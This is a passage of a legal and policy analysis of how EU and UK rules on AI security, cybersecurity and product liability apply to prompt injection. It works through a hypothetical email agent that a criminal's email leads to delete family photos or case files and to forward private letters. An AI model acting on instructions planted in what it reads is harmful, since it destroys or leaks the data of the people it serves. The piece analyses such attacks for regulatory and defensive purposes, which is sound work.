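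### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and border control. Under Article 15, these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not name prompt injection, but the general duty would probably cover it even if the list did not.

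Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A provider that expects some attacks to succeed can meet much of this requirement by detecting those attacks and limiting the damage. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the article requires measures that suit the risk and sets no acceptable failure rate. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

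Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying the Act's high-risk rules are now in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Providers of stand-alone systems would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026.

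### Passing the warning along

The UK and the standards institute ETSI have addressed permanent flaws in AI more directly, though only in voluntary documents. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It became the basis for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a European standard adopted that December. Both mention indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

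Both documents also say that developers must tell the system's operator, meaning the organisation that deploys it, about threats they "cannot" resolve, and that the operator must tell users. This is required of anyone who follows the standard, but describing the possible harm and what users should do about it is only recommended. An operator could therefore comply by telling users only that the threat exists, although research on warnings suggests that the recommended action helps most.

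ETSI states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. Elsewhere, it requires without qualification that developers and operators ensure their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody can fully meet that requirement if the statement about remaining risk is true. The more practical provisions require developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to have contingency plans for risks that updates cannot address. Neither document restricts AI agents to low-risk tasks, as one passage of the May 2026 joint guidance does.

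ETSI also lets operators consider cost and "their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls, while the Commission says that neither is enough to justify a manufacturer's decision under the Cyber Resilience Act. These positions are compatible because ETSI's covers how operators protect their own businesses, and the Commission's covers what manufacturers sell. But many companies do both, and one that used the ETSI standard for its product decisions could break the Act.

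### Making the manufacturer pay

The new product liability directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software that customers install or use through the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes it was defective unless the maker shows otherwise. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a victim win compensation.

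Makers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect while the maker controlled the product. The defence does not depend on whether anybody could have fixed the defect, so it is almost useless for a flaw that agencies and vendors have already publicly described as permanent. EU countries can also remove the defence in some circumstances.

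A warning does little to protect a maker from liability. According to the directive's introductory text, listing a product's dangers is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker also cannot reduce its liability because a hacker also contributed to the harm, or exclude liability in the contract.

Freshfields explains that a maker that can still update its software generally remains responsible for defects caused by its failure to supply a security update it could have supplied. If a flaw has no fix, the dispute would be about mitigations. For example, a victim could ask why the vendor offered a safer setting only to other customers.

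However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Privacy violations and purely financial losses do not count by themselves. The directive therefore mostly excludes leaks of confidential data, the most typical result of a prompt injection. US buyers of flawed processors faced a similar obstacle.

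### One email agent under these rules

Suppose a small company sells an email agent to households and law firms in the EU. The agent can read, delete and send messages. It uses a language model rented from a larger vendor, which has said publicly that prompt injection will never be fully solved.

If customers install the agent as an app, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the app and any server software the company wrote that the app needs to work. The rented model is probably a third-party component, whose security the company has to check. If customers only use the agent through a website, the Act generally does not apply. The product liability directive does not make this distinction, which is hard to justify on security grounds because the flaw and the possible harm are the same in both cases.

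The company's duties after an attack depend on what happened:

| Event | Report under the Cyber Resilience Act? | Claim under the product liability directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes an attack that nobody has used | No | No, because nobody has suffered harm |
| A criminal's email makes the agent delete a customer's family photos | Yes | Probably, if the customer cannot restore them free of charge |
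| A criminal's email makes the agent forward a customer's private letters | Yes | Probably not for the leak alone |
| A criminal's email makes the agent delete a law firm's case files | Yes | No, because the firm is not an individual and uses the data for work |
| Criminals exploit a rival's agent that uses the same model | No, unless they also exploit this one | Not against this company |

The table assumes the agent is an installed app that went on sale after 9 December 2026. The law firm might still sue under its contract, and data protection law would apply to the private letters.

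From December 2027, the company must also show that its app has no known exploitable vulnerability when it goes on sale. Its vendor's statement is no excuse, because the company is responsible for the whole product. If each of 10,000 customers received one injection a year, and about 1 in 35 succeeded, as in OpenAI's October 2026 figures for indirect attacks, about 290 would succeed each year. Real attackers may do better or worse than the test, but it would be hard to call the vulnerability merely theoretical.

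The company could tell customers to use the agent only with trusted senders, but that would fail for the same reason as the trusted-network disclaimer, because the company can foresee that customers will get email from strangers. It would have a stronger case if it prevented the agent from permanently deleting anything and used separate software to block messages to addresses that came from an untrusted email. It might also remove the agent's ability to send messages altogether. Customers would lose some convenience, and the company would have to decide whether the remaining product was worth selling.

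Article 15 of the AI Act would probably not apply to an ordinary email assistant. It could apply if the company marketed the agent for screening job applications, because the Act generally classifies AI used in hiring as high-risk.

### Does strict wording discourage candour?

Admitting that a flaw is permanent could count against a company in court or under a law on "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Its lawyers might therefore advise it to talk about "ongoing improvements" instead. A regulator could also ask why the company did not change the product's design. If vendors disclose less as a result, customers will know less about the risks they are taking.

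Prompt injection would still count as known even if a vendor said nothing about it. *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026), by the compliance software company Sorena AI, summarises how the Commission interpreted "known" in its March 2026 draft guidance. A vulnerability can become known through a public database, a researcher's private report, the maker's own tests or prominent coverage in reliable media. Vendors would not escape the rules by calling the problem something else, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any exploitable weakness. The liability directive also considers what anyone could have discovered, so a vendor gains nothing by claiming ignorance. Freshfields advises companies that keeping their internal files and public statements consistent can help their defence later.

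This reply is convincing for general statements such as OpenAI's, which contain nothing new to regulators. It is weaker for a vendor's own test results. A company that discovers an unusual attack on its agent has knowledge that could be used against it, while a competitor that tests less thoroughly may have nothing to disclose. The Act requires regular testing, but an authority will struggle to notice when a vendor skips a test. Publishing attack success rates is also voluntary, and a cautious lawyer could object to each figure. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring every vendor of a similar agent to publish results from the same independent test, so that being open would not put any one company at a disadvantage.
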